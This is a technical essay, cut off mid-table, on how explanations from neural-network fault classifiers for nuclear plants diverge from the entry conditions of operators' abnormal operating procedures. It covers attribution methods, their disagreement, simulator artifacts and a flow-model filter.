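# When a classifier's explanation does not match the operator's procedure

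## How operators diagnose by procedure and how a classifier does it

Operators of a nuclear power plant diagnose a fault by comparing the alarms and readings in their control room with the symptoms in a written procedure. For decades, engineers have tried to help them with programs that name the fault directly. Many recent programs are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until they give the right answers on example data. A diagnosis alone is of limited use to an operator who has to act on it, so several research groups now add an explanation, usually a ranking of the measurements that most influenced the diagnosis. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the measurements ranked highest can differ from those the procedure tells operators to check.

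A leak in a steam generator tube is one example. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor runs through thin tubes and boils a separate circuit of water around them, so a leaking tube lets reactor water escape into the steam side. *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares the entry conditions for this fault (the signs by which an operator knows that a procedure applies) with the explanation of a network's diagnosis. The entry conditions concern the reactor side, which is losing water: the pressurizer, which is a tank that keeps the reactor coolant under pressure, the reactor coolant system, and the equipment that tops it up. The network diagnosed the fault correctly, but the explanation included the steam generator and a low-pressure feedwater heater, which warms water on its way back to the steam generator.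 An operator checking the diagnosis against the entry conditions would not have found the heater among them.

### Finding the right procedure

An abnormal operating procedure (AOP) gives written instructions for one kind of disturbance that has not yet become an emergency, such as a leaking pipe or a stuck valve. If the situation gets worse, operators switch to emergency operating procedures. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* (Choi and Lee, 2020) places the dividing line at a reactor trip, when the reactor protection system detects that the plant has crossed a preset limit and shuts the reactor down.

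One AOP may cover several causes, each with its own sub-procedure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Abnormality diagnosis model for nuclear power plants using two-stage gated recurrent units*, give the example of the charging water system, which pumps coolant back into the reactor circuit. Its AOP has separate sub-procedures for a tripped pump, a faulty valve and a leaking line. Each sub-procedure has its own entry conditions, which consist of around ten symptoms, including alarms that should sound and readings that should change. Operators can identify all of these symptoms from the main control room.

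In use, the sequence starts when readings drift out of their normal range, some of them cross a setpoint, and alarms go off. For a tube leak, one alarm comes from radiation monitors, because reactor water carries radioactivity into a steam circuit that should contain almost none. Inspectors from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, check whether plants set the alarm thresholds on these monitors appropriately, so that operators notice a growing leak.

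Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe several steps between an alarm and the choice of an AOP, in which the operator interprets how the plant is behaving, forms an idea of its state and weighs alternative causes. The operator can make a mistake at any step, such as missing one critical alarm among many, believing a broken sensor, or confusing two causes with similar effects. Comparing the plant with the procedure also takes judgment. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, note that different operators can interpret the same procedure differently.

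Less serious events are harder to tell apart than emergencies, partly because there are more of them. The APR-1400, the Korean reactor design that Kim and colleagues studied, has seven emergency procedures, and after a trip a flowchart leads operators to the right one within several minutes. It has 82 abnormal operating procedures (AOPs) with 224 sub-procedures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Consistency check algorithm for validation and re-diagnosis* that several AOPs may share a symptom and that alarms can affect one another. An emergency causes rapid changes that spread through the coolant, turbine and electrical systems, while an abnormal event in one component may leave most of the plant's readings unchanged.

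Small faults also show slowly. Operators can confirm the alarms related to a large charging line leak within a couple of minutes. With a small leak, the first alarm comes only after several minutes, and enough symptoms to identify the event may not appear for tens of minutes. Meanwhile the disturbance may grow into an emergency.

The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) distinguishes two kinds of emergency procedure. Symptom-based procedures tie operators' actions to the plant's readings, so operators can act without first identifying the accident. Event-based procedures help only after operators have identified the event, and they cover only events that somebody foresaw. The agency therefore prefers symptom-based procedures. It draws this distinction only for emergencies, but AOPs are organised by cause and seem to share the weakness of event-based procedures, since an operator must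 identify the cause to find the right AOP.

Nobody can compare a live plant with more than 200 sets of entry conditions. Kim and colleagues conceded in 2020 that operators tend to decide from knowledge and experience. If so, operators probably use entry conditions more often to confirm a suspicion than to form one. An operator who receives a diagnosis from a network is in much the same position, with a candidate diagnosis to check.

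The check matters because every later action depends on the choice. Choi and Lee use the term "global misdiagnosis" for selecting the wrong response procedure, which leads to a series of wrong tasks. They also cite the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve had stuck open while its indicator showed it closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off the safety injection that had started automatically to cool the core.

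### Why operators cannot set the procedure aside

Even if operators already rely on experience, regulation is one obstacle to their relying in the same way on a network that is nearly always right. Under the IAEA's safety requirements, staff must carry out all activities important to safety according to written procedures. If they cannot follow a procedure, the agency's guidance is that they should report it and the plant should analyse the causes.

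In the process the agency recommends, operating staff draft each procedure and people with at least equal qualifications review it. The operations manager then approves it for a trial. Someone who neither drafted nor reviewed it tries it out, on the real system where possible and otherwise in a simulation, and a draft that fails goes back for rewriting. The plant manager gives the final approval. The procedure is reviewed again at set intervals, usually of one or two years, and any change goes through the same process. Operators train on the current version and retrain when it changes. An explanation that a network produces during an event has not been reviewed, tried out or used in training, and the operator may be seeing that combination of measurements for the first time.

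Operators can also check a procedure's conditions by hand. The agency wants procedures to identify the relevant sensors and alarms properly and to be easy for operating staff to understand and use. To check a condition about the pressurizer level, for example, the operator looks at an instrument. Two people can read it separately and compare readings without trusting any program, and an investigator can later establish from the records whether the condition held.

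### How a classifier arrives at a diagnosis

A classifier assigns plant data to one event from a fixed list of events, called classes. To build one, engineers need many correctly labeled examples of each event. Real plants have recorded too few abnormal events, so the examples come from a simulator. For their 2022 paper, Kim and colleagues started a simulated plant at full power, injected a malfunction such as a stuck valve or a stopped pump, and recorded 2,829 parameters every second for one minute. They varied the size and timing of the malfunction to produce 300 runs for each of 34 sub-procedures, and labeled each run with the name of its sub-procedure. They left out runs in which the reactor tripped within the minute, and runs in which no alarm sounded and nothing changed.

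To train the network, a program passes a run through it, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the network's weights (the multipliers that connect one layer to the next) to make the correct label more probable. It repeats this many thousands of times. No one gives the network the entry conditions, and what it learns depends on the runs and the measurements in them. Shin and colleagues trained on 391 measurements grouped under thirty plant systems, none of which was radiation monitoring. A radiation alarm that matters a great deal to an operator during a tube leak could therefore hardly appear in that network's explanation. Cho and Lee add that a trained model may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training runs, and that faulty instruments and differences between the simulator and the real plant can reduce its performance.

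The last layer of the network yields one raw score for each class. Write these as z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which engineers read as probabilities:

S(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

With three classes and raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to every raw score would not change the probabilities, because the ratio between two of them depends only on the difference between their raw scores. Training therefore favours measurements that separate the classes, which may not be the ones a procedure's author would choose to describe an event.

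Because the probabilities must add up to one, the classifier also gives a fault that is missing from its list the name of one that is on it. Kim and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in 2022 with a design in which one network picks the AOP and another picks the sub-procedure within it. When the first network picked the wrong AOP, the second had only wrong sub-procedures to choose from.

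The class boundary between two events is the set of readings at which their raw scores are equal. With only two measurements, the boundary is a line on a plot that has an axis for each measurement and a point for each run. Tube leaks might lie on one side and charging line breaks on the other. An entry condition such as "level below the setpoint" would also be a line on this plot, straight and at right angles to the level axis, so an operator can tell from the level gauge alone which side the plant is on. The network's line may slant or bend, so the network's diagnosis depends on both readings at once. With hundreds of measurements, nobody can draw the boundary.

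### Relevance scores

Explanation methods summarise the classifier's computation in a form a person can read. For a given diagnosis, they assign each input a relevance score, which measures how much that input contributed to the class in question. A display can then rank the inputs or colour the matching parts of a plant diagram. The common methods differ in what they mean by "contributed".

Gradient methods measure a reading's relevance by how much the raw score for the diagnosed class changes when that reading changes slightly and the others stay fixed. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂z/∂x, which a computer can calculate for all inputs in a single backward pass through the network. A saliency map uses the size of the gradient as the relevance score. Grad-CAM is a related method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over data laid out like an image and produce internal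 maps of where each filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class's score with respect to each map, averages it to get one weight per map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. The result is a map of broad regions, often too coarse to single out one sensor. Both methods can miss a reading so far from normal that it has already settled the diagnosis, because a small change in that reading no longer affects the score and the gradient is close to zero.

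Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works more like bookkeeping. It begins with the score of the diagnosed class and hands it back through the network layer by layer, so that each unit (one of the small sums that make up a layer) divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied. The formula that Shin and colleagues give is, in slightly simplified notation,

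Rⱼ = Σᵢ [ aⱼwⱼᵢ / (Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ + ε) ] Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i in the later layer, aⱼ is the output of unit j in the layer before it, wⱼᵢ is the weight between them, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive about 6 and 2. Shin and colleagues chose LRP because it uses the network's internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. They then switched to a variant that passes back only positive contributions, to avoid giving the operator conflicting information. This variant hides evidence against the diagnosis, which an operator might well want when deciding whether to believe it.

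SHAP scores each input using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. The inputs are the members and the classifier's output is the winnings. An input's score is the change in output when it joins the inputs already present, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the network gives a tube leak a probability of 0.2 with neither of two measurements, 0.5 with the heater temperature alone, 0.4 with the pressurizer level alone and 0.9 with both. The heater temperature adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. The same calculation gives the pressurizer level 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A network cannot run with an input missing, so engineers substitute a reference value, and the scores depend on which value they pick. The number of possible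 groups of inputs also doubles with each extra measurement, so with hundreds of inputs engineers have to approximate the scores.

A high score for the heater temperature means only that the temperature counted towards the diagnosis, whichever method produced the score. The operator still has to look at the reading to see whether it is rising or falling, and open the procedure to see whether any entry condition holds.

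### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the classifier used, from its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to the person reading it. For example, a network might recognise tube leaks from the feedwater heater's temperature alone. An explanation that highlights the heater would be faithful, but it may well strike an operator as odd. One that highlights the pressurizer would look right to the same operator but would be unfaithful, because the pressurizer has no effect on the network's answer.

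Engineers can test faithfulness without asking any operator. Shin and colleagues use a deletion test, in which they replace the measurement that has the highest relevance score with the value it would have had at that moment in normal operation, then run the classifier again. They continue down the ranking for up to ten measurements. If the explanation is faithful, the classifier's performance should drop quickly. The test is imperfect because mixing a few normal readings with those from a leaking plant may produce a state that no real plant could reach, and a network's behaviour there is hard to interpret. Testing plausibility requires operators to judge the explanation, and Shin and colleagues leave a usability evaluation of their display to future work.

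## Ten plant states told apart by ten measurements

Shin and Lee's December 2020 paper, *Reliable Abnormality Diagnosis Model for Nuclear Power Plant Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, examines which measurements a diagnosis network relies on. They work at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea, which also produced the tube leak example. They used a simulator to generate 50 runs for each of ten plant states (normal operation and nine faults). Each run held 944 control-room measurements over 60 seconds, which the network received as a grid, much like an image. The trained network identified the right state in 99.33% of the validation runs, which are held out of the training data to check the result.

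Shin and Lee then took one correctly diagnosed run for each state and calculated relevance scores with two methods, the saliency map and guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by a finer gradient map so that individual measurements stand out. They averaged each measurement's relevance over the run and recorded the measurement with the highest average.

| Plant state | Top measurement, saliency map | Top measurement, guided Grad-CAM |
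|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | CONFV191 | CVCTT216 |
| Steam generator tube leak | MFWTT129A | SPDIT4 |
| Charging line break | CVCFT142A | CVCLT149 |
| Letdown line leak | NBXIT6 | CVCFT121 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | MGPTT17 | TCS_15_B |
| Circulating water tube leak | SPDIT4 | T701 |
| Reactor coolant pump fault | RHRTT613 | BDSTT73 |
| Main steam line break | CHSRT312 | FPCFT80 |
| Low-pressure feedwater heater fault | CONPT25 | T701 |
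| High-pressure feedwater heater fault | MFWST33 | CCWLT2 |

The two methods agree on none of the ten states. Shin and Lee list the measurements only by tag, but the tags seem to follow the usual pattern for plant instruments, where the first letters identify the system and the later ones the type of reading. If so, both top measurements for the charging line break come from the chemical and volume control system, which includes the charging line. One is a flow and the other a level, and an operator would probably accept either. The top measurements for the reactor coolant pump fault appear to be temperatures in the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after shutdown, and in the blowdown system, which drains impurities from the steam generators. Few operators would look there first.

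Shin and Lee trained new networks on only the selected measurements to check that those measurements mattered. The network trained on the ten from the saliency map classified every validation run correctly. Guided Grad-CAM had picked T701 for two states, so it gave only nine different measurements. The network trained on those nine reached 96% accuracy. Shin and Lee concluded that both methods had identified the measurements that the original model used.

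Their results support the weaker conclusion that the ten measurements hold enough information to separate the states. The accuracy comes from a retrained network, and the original may have relied on other measurements. The two selections share only one tag, SPDIT4, yet each was enough, or nearly enough, to separate the states, and there may be many more such selections among the 944 measurements. Shin and Lee do not report a network trained on ten randomly picked measurements, a comparison that would have shown how special the chosen ones were. The improvement from 99.33% to 100% is too small to mean much, since a single mistake in 150 runs would account for it.

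In a later journal version, *An interpretable convolutional neural network for nuclear power plant abnormal events*, Shin, Bae and colleagues (2023) added a third explanation method, based on Shapley values, and averaged the results of the two methods that performed best. This left six measurements, enough to separate ten plant states. They wanted to reduce the number of measurements an operator has to watch.

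### Separating events and describing them

Counting the possible combinations of readings helps explain why six measurements can be enough to tell ten states apart. Suppose an operator notes only whether each reading is low, normal or high. Two readings then have nine possible combinations and three have 27, so three well-chosen readings could in principle separate ten states. Five readings have 243 combinations, more than the 224 sub-procedures of the APR-1400. Real faults are not spread so evenly over the combinations, but a classifier can still tell states apart with far fewer measurements than the procedures mention.

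A sub-procedure describes a fault by listing around ten symptoms, because an operator has to recognise the fault among everything else that might go wrong, perhaps with one instrument broken. Some symptoms, such as a falling pressurizer level, occur in several faults. They belong in the procedure for each of those faults because they tell the operator what is happening to the plant, but they do little to distinguish those faults. Shin and colleagues acknowledged this difference in 2025, writing that operators go by the broader characteristics in the entry conditions, whereas the network's explanation presents the features that best distinguish one event from the others.

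The difference is easiest to see when all the faults are of one kind. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, simulated 356 breaks in the coolant pipes of the HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. Their program had to identify the size of each break and whether the broken pipe carried hot water out of the reactor vessel or cooler water back. For medium-sized breaks, the three most important of the 38 measurements were the water levels in the reactor vessel, the steam generator and the pressurizer, followed by two coolant temperatures. Coolant pressure was not in the top five, although a loss of pressure is one of the most obvious signs of a broken coolant pipe, possibly because pressure falls in every run and is therefore less useful for telling the breaks apart. Li and colleagues write that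 the interpretation makes sense only if the important measurements differ significantly between the conditions compared.

An invented example with two measurements shows how the list of events shapes the explanation. Let L be the deviation of the pressurizer level from normal and T the deviation of a feedwater temperature, in arbitrary units. In event A the level falls and the temperature rises, so L = −1 and T = 1. In event B only the level falls, so L = −1 and T = 0. In normal operation both are 0. The procedure for event A gives low level as the entry condition and does not mention the temperature. Suppose that training produces these raw scores, and that the classifier chooses the class with the highest:

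A = 4T  
B = −2L  
normal = 1

The scores for A, B and normal operation are 4, 2 and 1 in event A; 0, 2 and 1 in event B; and 0, 0 and 1 in normal operation. The classifier is right each time, but its score for A does not depend on the level, L. A gradient method or LRP would attribute A's score entirely to the temperature, and that explanation would be faithful. The level cannot help tell A from B because it falls equally in both, and the temperature is enough to tell A from normal operation.

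An engineer could explain the probability of A instead of its raw score. The explanation would then include the level, but as evidence against A, because a low level raises the score of B. The operator would see the procedure's entry condition counted against a correct diagnosis.

Now suppose event C can also occur in the plant, in which the temperature rises but the level stays normal (L = 0 and T = 1). The classifier has no class for C. Its scores are 4, 0 and 1, so it diagnoses A. The softmax function gives this wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for a real event A, because the normal level removes the evidence for B. An operator who looked at the level gauge would see at once that the entry condition for A did not hold.

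If engineers add C to the list and retrain, these scores would work:

A = 3T − 3L − 2  
B = −2L  
C = 2T  
normal = 1

| Plant state | L | T | Old scores (A, B, normal) | New scores (A, B, C, normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | −1 | 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1 |
| Event B | −1 | 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| Event C | 0 | 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 1 |
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 0, 1 |

In event A, the temperature and the level now each add 3 to A's score, so the level supplies half of the contribution from the inputs. The −2 is a constant and belongs to neither input. Event A looks the same in the plant as before, and nobody has changed its procedure. The explanation changed because the list now includes another event with the same temperature, and no classifier can separate the two without using the level.

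The nuclear studies used far shorter lists of plant states than a real plant would need. Shin and Lee used ten states in 2020, and the 2025 study used sixteen. Shin and colleagues want to extend their 2025 design to the whole range of abnormal events. A longer list might bring the explanations closer to the entry conditions, because the classifier would have to rule out more events. It might also move them further away, because a symptom becomes less useful for telling events apart when an added event shares it. Neither study retrained its network on a longer list to see how the explanations changed.

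The dependence is explicit in another design from the group. In *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2023) gave each of 15 faults its own small network, which decides only whether that fault is present. To choose the measurements for each network, they labeled runs of its fault as 1 and runs of the other faults as 0, then used a program to pick the measurements that best separated the two groups. Adding a sixteenth fault would add runs labeled 0 for every existing network and could change any of the selections.

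That design was meant to diagnose two faults at once, which can occur in 105 pairs. According to the study, the readings may then differ from the symptoms in either procedure. For example, if both the charging line and the letdown line fail, the two faults affect some of the same measurements, and the readings show a mixture of their effects. The mismatch is then partly due to the procedure, which describes the symptoms of one fault at a time.

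A mismatch that comes from the list of events is no reason to distrust the classifier while only listed events occur. In the invented example, the first classifier never confused A and B, but it was weak on an event that nobody had included. An operator can guard against that by checking the entry condition that the explanation left out.

### Sensors that move together

Many readings in a plant rise and fall together, because they measure the same water at different points or because one piece of equipment responds to another. A network can learn to recognise a fault from any of them, and nothing in its training favours the one in the procedure, so the explanation may point to a different one. This would explain how two almost entirely different selections could both work in the 2020 study.

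The deletion test in the 2025 study also suggests that the measurements LRP ranked highest shared much of their information with the rest of the 391. Shin and colleagues reset the highest-ranked measurements one after another and summed the network's performance over ten steps, which gave 9.38. A network that lost nothing would apparently score 10.

Correlation also makes an explanation harder to define, because a Shapley value depends on what engineers substitute for an absent measurement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common choices. Engineers can use reference values regardless of the other readings, or values that normally occur with those readings. The two choices give the same Shapley values only if the measurements are independent.

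Suppose a network reads only gauge 1 and outputs 1 when it is high and 0 when it is low. Gauge 2 always matches gauge 1, and both are high half the time, so the average output is 0.5. When both gauges are high, the output is 1, a rise of 0.5 above the average. If engineers use reference values to explain this output, gauge 1 gets credit for the whole rise and gauge 2 gets none. If they use values that normally occur together, each gauge gets 0.25, because knowing either one is as good as knowing both. If the procedure names gauge 2, the second explanation will look better to an operator, even though the network never reads that gauge.

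A stand-in is harmless as long as it changes together with the measurement it replaces. The two can stop changing together when a sensor breaks or when an unfamiliar fault affects only one of them. A mismatch caused by a stand-in is therefore a reason to test the network with broken sensors and unusual faults, and to distrust it only if it fails those tests.

### Patterns that exist only in the simulator

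A network can also learn something about the simulator that is not true of the plant. One way this might happen is through rescaling, a routine step in preparing data. In 2025, Shin and colleagues rescaled every measurement using its minimum and maximum so that readings with large numbers would not dominate the others. This also enlarges tiny differences, so a temperature that varied by a hundredth of a degree across all the runs would cover the same range as one that varied by fifty degrees. If a simulator adds no sensor noise, that hundredth of a degree might identify a fault perfectly, but in a real plant the noise would hide it.

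The choice of runs can have a similar effect. The 2025 study simulated charging line breaks at severity settings from 10 to 100, but simulated losses of condenser vacuum only from 45 to 50. (The condenser turns steam from the turbine back into water, and works under a vacuum.) A network trained on this narrow range might recognise the condenser fault by something that happens only at those severities.

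Validation accuracy does not reveal either problem if the validation runs come from the same simulator, as they did in the 2020 study. Cho and Lee, in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, compare the risk to that of a self-driving car meeting complex roads or extreme weather. In these cases the operator does have reason to distrust the network itself, even when its diagnosis happens to be right.

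It can be hard to tell whether an odd measurement belongs to this group. For the tube leak, the saliency map in the 2020 study highlighted what looks like a main feedwater temperature. The 2025 explanation also included a temperature on the feedwater side, although the network and the explanation method were different, so this is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The cause could plausibly be physical, because a leaking tube adds water to the steam generator and may change how the feedwater system behaves. But both networks were trained on data from the same make of simulator, and an error in its feedwater model could have affected both.

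### Different networks trained on the same data

Training on the same measurements and the same list of events can produce different networks. In the invented example, engineers could have kept the old scores for A, B and normal operation and given the new event the score C = 5T + 3L. The scores for A, B, C and normal operation would then be 4, 2, 2 and 1 during event A, and 4, 0, 5 and 1 during event C. All four diagnoses are right again. The level now separates A from C only through C's score, so an explanation of A's raw score mentions only the temperature. This classifier and the one in which the level supplies half of A's score would get identical results on any accuracy test using these four states.

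In the 2025 study, one network received the measurements in random order and another received them grouped by plant component. Their accuracies on 315 new runs were 0.9999 and 0.9998, but the random-order network's relevance scores were spread over more parts of the plant.

When two networks do equally well in thorough tests, a difference between their explanations is no reason to distrust either diagnosis. It is still a practical problem, because operators who have learned to expect one explanation for a tube leak may see another after engineers retrain the network, even though the plant and the procedure have not changed.

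### Explanation methods that disagree

The disagreement in the 2020 table comes from the methods themselves, since both explained the same network and the same runs. Such disagreement is common outside nuclear engineering too. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks. For explanations of the same prediction, the median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Sarpong and Commey also cite a mathematical result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

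*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes the disagreement mainly to how the methods measure effects, and less to differences in quality. The last version of the invented classifier, with C = 5T + 3L, illustrates this. In event C the level is normal, so L = 0 and adds nothing to C's score. A method that divides up the score would give all the relevance to the temperature. A saliency map would give the temperature 5 and the level 3, because the score would drop by 3 for each unit the level fell. Both answers are correct, but an operator who took the saliency map to mean that something was wrong with the level would find the gauge normal.

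Shin and Lee's comparison may also make the disagreement look worse than it is, because it covers only the top measurement for each state. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that methods with low or medium agreement agreed more when the comparison included more of the top-ranked inputs. Many of the 944 measurements are near-duplicates, so two methods can easily pick different gauges for the same thing. This may have happened with the charging line break.

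The settings used within a single method also affect the explanation. Shin, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Data Transformation to Enhance Explainability of Abnormality Diagnosis for Nuclear Power Plants*, used guided Grad-CAM to colour a map of the plant. For a broken tube in a low-pressure feedwater heater, averaging the relevance scores over 20 seconds instead of the first 60 brought out the area around the tube. For a fault in a main steam isolation valve, which can shut off the steam leaving a steam generator, they gave more weight to measurements that had changed a lot in the previous 15 seconds and left out weak scores. This reduced the number of highlighted systems from six to four, but it also lowered the relevance near the faulty valve.

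The reference value is another such setting. Li and colleagues measured importance by replacing parts of the data with 0.5 and seeing how the network's internal summary of the run changed. They avoided 0 because they had trained the network to cope with missing data, represented as zeros, so replacing data with 0 might have had little effect. An engineer who used 0 without considering this might have concluded that few of the measurements mattered.

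Engineers can use a deletion test to compare methods on a given network. In the 2025 study, LRP scored 9.38, Grad-CAM 9.60 and the saliency map 9.96, where lower is better. Resetting the ten measurements that the saliency map ranked highest had almost no effect on the diagnosis, so its ranking was a poor guide to what that network used. The 2020 network was different, but this result is a reason for caution about the saliency column in the table. If two methods explain the same diagnosis differently, the operator should distrust the explanation, because the disagreement is weak evidence of whether the diagnosis is right.

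An unexpected measurement looks the same on the screen whatever caused it to appear, but engineers can narrow down the cause before they install the system. If the measurement disappears when they apply another explanation method to the same network, the first method may be responsible. If it disappears when they retrain on the same data, it probably depended on the particular network. If it disappears when they add events, it probably depended on the list of events. If it remains after all these checks, they still need to know whether the real plant responds the same way, and few plant records exist for most abnormal events.

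## Filtering explanations through a model of the plant's physical flows

Engineers can remove some of the unexpected measurements from an explanation before an operator sees it. Shin and colleagues based their rule for what to remove on how water, steam and heat move through the plant. If a fault in one system can disturb another through these flows, the second system may stay in the explanation. They filter explanations because, as they write in the conclusion of their 2025 paper, operators will get little use from an explanation they cannot reconcile with the entry conditions or their own knowledge.

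The filter is the second half of their design. In the first half, they arranged the network's inputs like a map of the plant, hoping this would concentrate the relevance scores in fewer places.

### A network that reads a map of the plant

The data came from 3KEYMASTER, a simulator of a generic pressurized water reactor with two coolant loops. Shin and colleagues recorded 425 runs of 60 seconds each, covering normal operation and 15 abnormal events, and spaced the severities of each event evenly. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for validation.

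The network processes the plant data one second at a time. For each of the 391 measurements, it receives the current value and the change over five seconds. A pressurizer level that is normal but falling therefore gives the network different input from one that is normal and steady. Engineers call the two sets of numbers channels, like the colour channels of a photograph. Shin and colleagues used two channels because earlier work had found that a two-channel network classified abnormal events better than a one-channel network.

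Each channel is a grid of 38 by 50 cells. Each of the thirty plant systems has its own region of the grid, positioned to reflect its place in the plant, and some measurements appear more than once to fill the space. The map does not show where individual pumps and valves sit within a system. The network's filters cover three by three cells, so they combine each reading with its neighbours, which usually belong to the same system. In a random arrangement, the neighbours might be a turbine temperature and a tank level, and the network would need more layers or larger filters to connect related readings.

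Shin and colleagues used the deletion test to check whether the arrangement improved the explanations. They compared the map with two simpler networks that received the measurements in a single row, one in random order and one grouped by system. After ten resets, the area under the performance curve was 9.38 for the map, 9.69 for the random row and 9.43 for the grouped row, which correspond to average performances of 93.8%, 96.9% and 94.3%. Lower is better. Grouping the measurements accounts for most of the improvement over the random row, and the two-dimensional map lowers the average by only another half a percentage point. Shin and colleagues do not report how much the area varies when they retrain the same network, so the half point could be chance.

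A comparison between different networks is also hard to interpret. If a network relies a little on each of a hundred measurements, resetting ten of them will barely affect its performance, even when the explanation has ranked all hundred correctly. The high score of the random row may therefore reflect how that network works more than how good its explanation is. The comparison of explanation methods avoids this problem because it used one network throughout. LRP did best there, but it led Grad-CAM by only about two percentage points of average performance.

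### Relevance scores without the evidence against

In the notation used earlier, the positive-only version of LRP that Shin and colleagues chose has the formula

Rⱼ = Σᵢ [ (aⱼwⱼᵢ)⁺ / (Σₖ (aₖwₖᵢ)⁺ + ε) ] Rᵢ

where the raised plus sign means that any negative number becomes zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its sum. The ordinary formula divides by the total of 2 and gives the inputs about 12, 4 and −8. The positive-only formula divides by 4 and gives them about 6, 2 and 0. The first two inputs get exactly the scores they would have had if the third did not exist.

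Shin and colleagues then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The explanation still covers the whole plant. For a leak in the component cooling water system, which carries heat away from other equipment, the raw heat map was strongest around that system but also highlighted areas with no clear connection to the leak. They use the filter to remove those areas.

### Describing a plant by its flows

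The filter relies on multilevel flow modelling (MFM), a method of describing a plant by what its parts do with matter and energy. *An introduction to multilevel flow modeling* (Lind, 2011) explains the method with a water mill. One group of functions describes the water. A source supplies it, a transport carries it down a channel, a storage holds it in the buckets of the wheel, and a sink takes it away downstream. A second group describes the energy that turns the millstone, and a third describes the grain as it becomes flour. Links between the groups record that the water provides the energy and the energy moves the grain.

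The model describes each function only as normal, high or low, and fixed rules determine how a disturbance in one function affects the next. If the miller opens the sluice gate, more water enters the channel and the amount stored there becomes high. That raises the flow to the wheel, then the energy reaching the millstone, and finally the output of flour. A program can also apply the rules in reverse to list the possible causes of a flour shortage.

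The rules depend on what drives each flow. *Functional Modelling for Fault Diagnosis and its application for NPP* (Lind and Zhang, 2014) models a ship's cooling system in which an auxiliary tank drains by gravity, so a low water level in the tank reduces the flow. A pump sets the flow in the engine's own cooling circuit, and in the model the amount of stored water does not affect it.

Nuclear engineers were familiar with such models before anyone applied them to a network's explanations. According to Song, Reinartz and colleagues in *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants*, engineers have used them extensively in alarm management because the models show how one alarm leads to another.

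Shin and colleagues modeled all thirty systems in their simulator using three mass flows and three energy flows. One mass flow covers the reactor coolant and the system that controls its volume and chemistry. Another covers the steam generator and the steam side. The energy flows include the heat that passes between the coolant and the steam side.

To simulate a fault, they set one or two functions to high or low. For example, for a leak in the letdown line, which takes coolant out of the reactor circuit, they set the function that carries water to the letdown heat exchanger to low. A program called MFMSuite then works out what the disturbance could affect. It produces a consequence tree, which starts at the fault and splits wherever the disturbance can spread in more than one direction. Each branch is one path from the fault to a final consequence.

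### Choosing one branch

The classifier's diagnosis determines which consequence tree the filter uses. The filter then takes five steps:

1. For each system, find the highest relevance score among its measurements.
2. For each branch of the tree, add up the scores of the systems on it.
3. Choose the branch with the highest total.
4. Show the operator the systems on that branch.
5. Leave out the measurements that belong to any other system.

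The operator sees the result as red markers on a plant map, with larger markers for more relevant systems. Selecting a relevant system's name opens live graphs of its highest-scoring measurements. Shin and colleagues left the classifier's probabilities and the relevance scores themselves off the main screen to keep it simple. For the leak in the component cooling water system, the filtered map mainly showed that system and the residual heat removal system.

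The display shows only one branch so that the operator sees a consistent chain of effects. It omits a system with a high relevance score if that system lies on a different branch, even when the fault could physically have disturbed it. The filter can therefore remove good evidence as well as stray evidence. For instance, a tube leak moves water from the reactor side to the steam side, and an operator might want to see the effects on both.

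### Three test cases

Shin and colleagues tested the design on three faults, at severities absent from the network's training data. For each fault, they compared the systems in the entry conditions with the leading systems before and after filtering.

| Fault | Systems in the entry conditions | LRP before filtering | Display after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Pressurizer; reactor coolant system; volume control tank; charging system | Essential service water; steam generator; low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator; low-pressure feedwater heater; pressurizer |
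| Loss of seal injection water to a reactor coolant pump | Reactor coolant pump | Reactor coolant pump; reactor; moisture and reheat steam | Reactor coolant pump; reactor; volume control tank |
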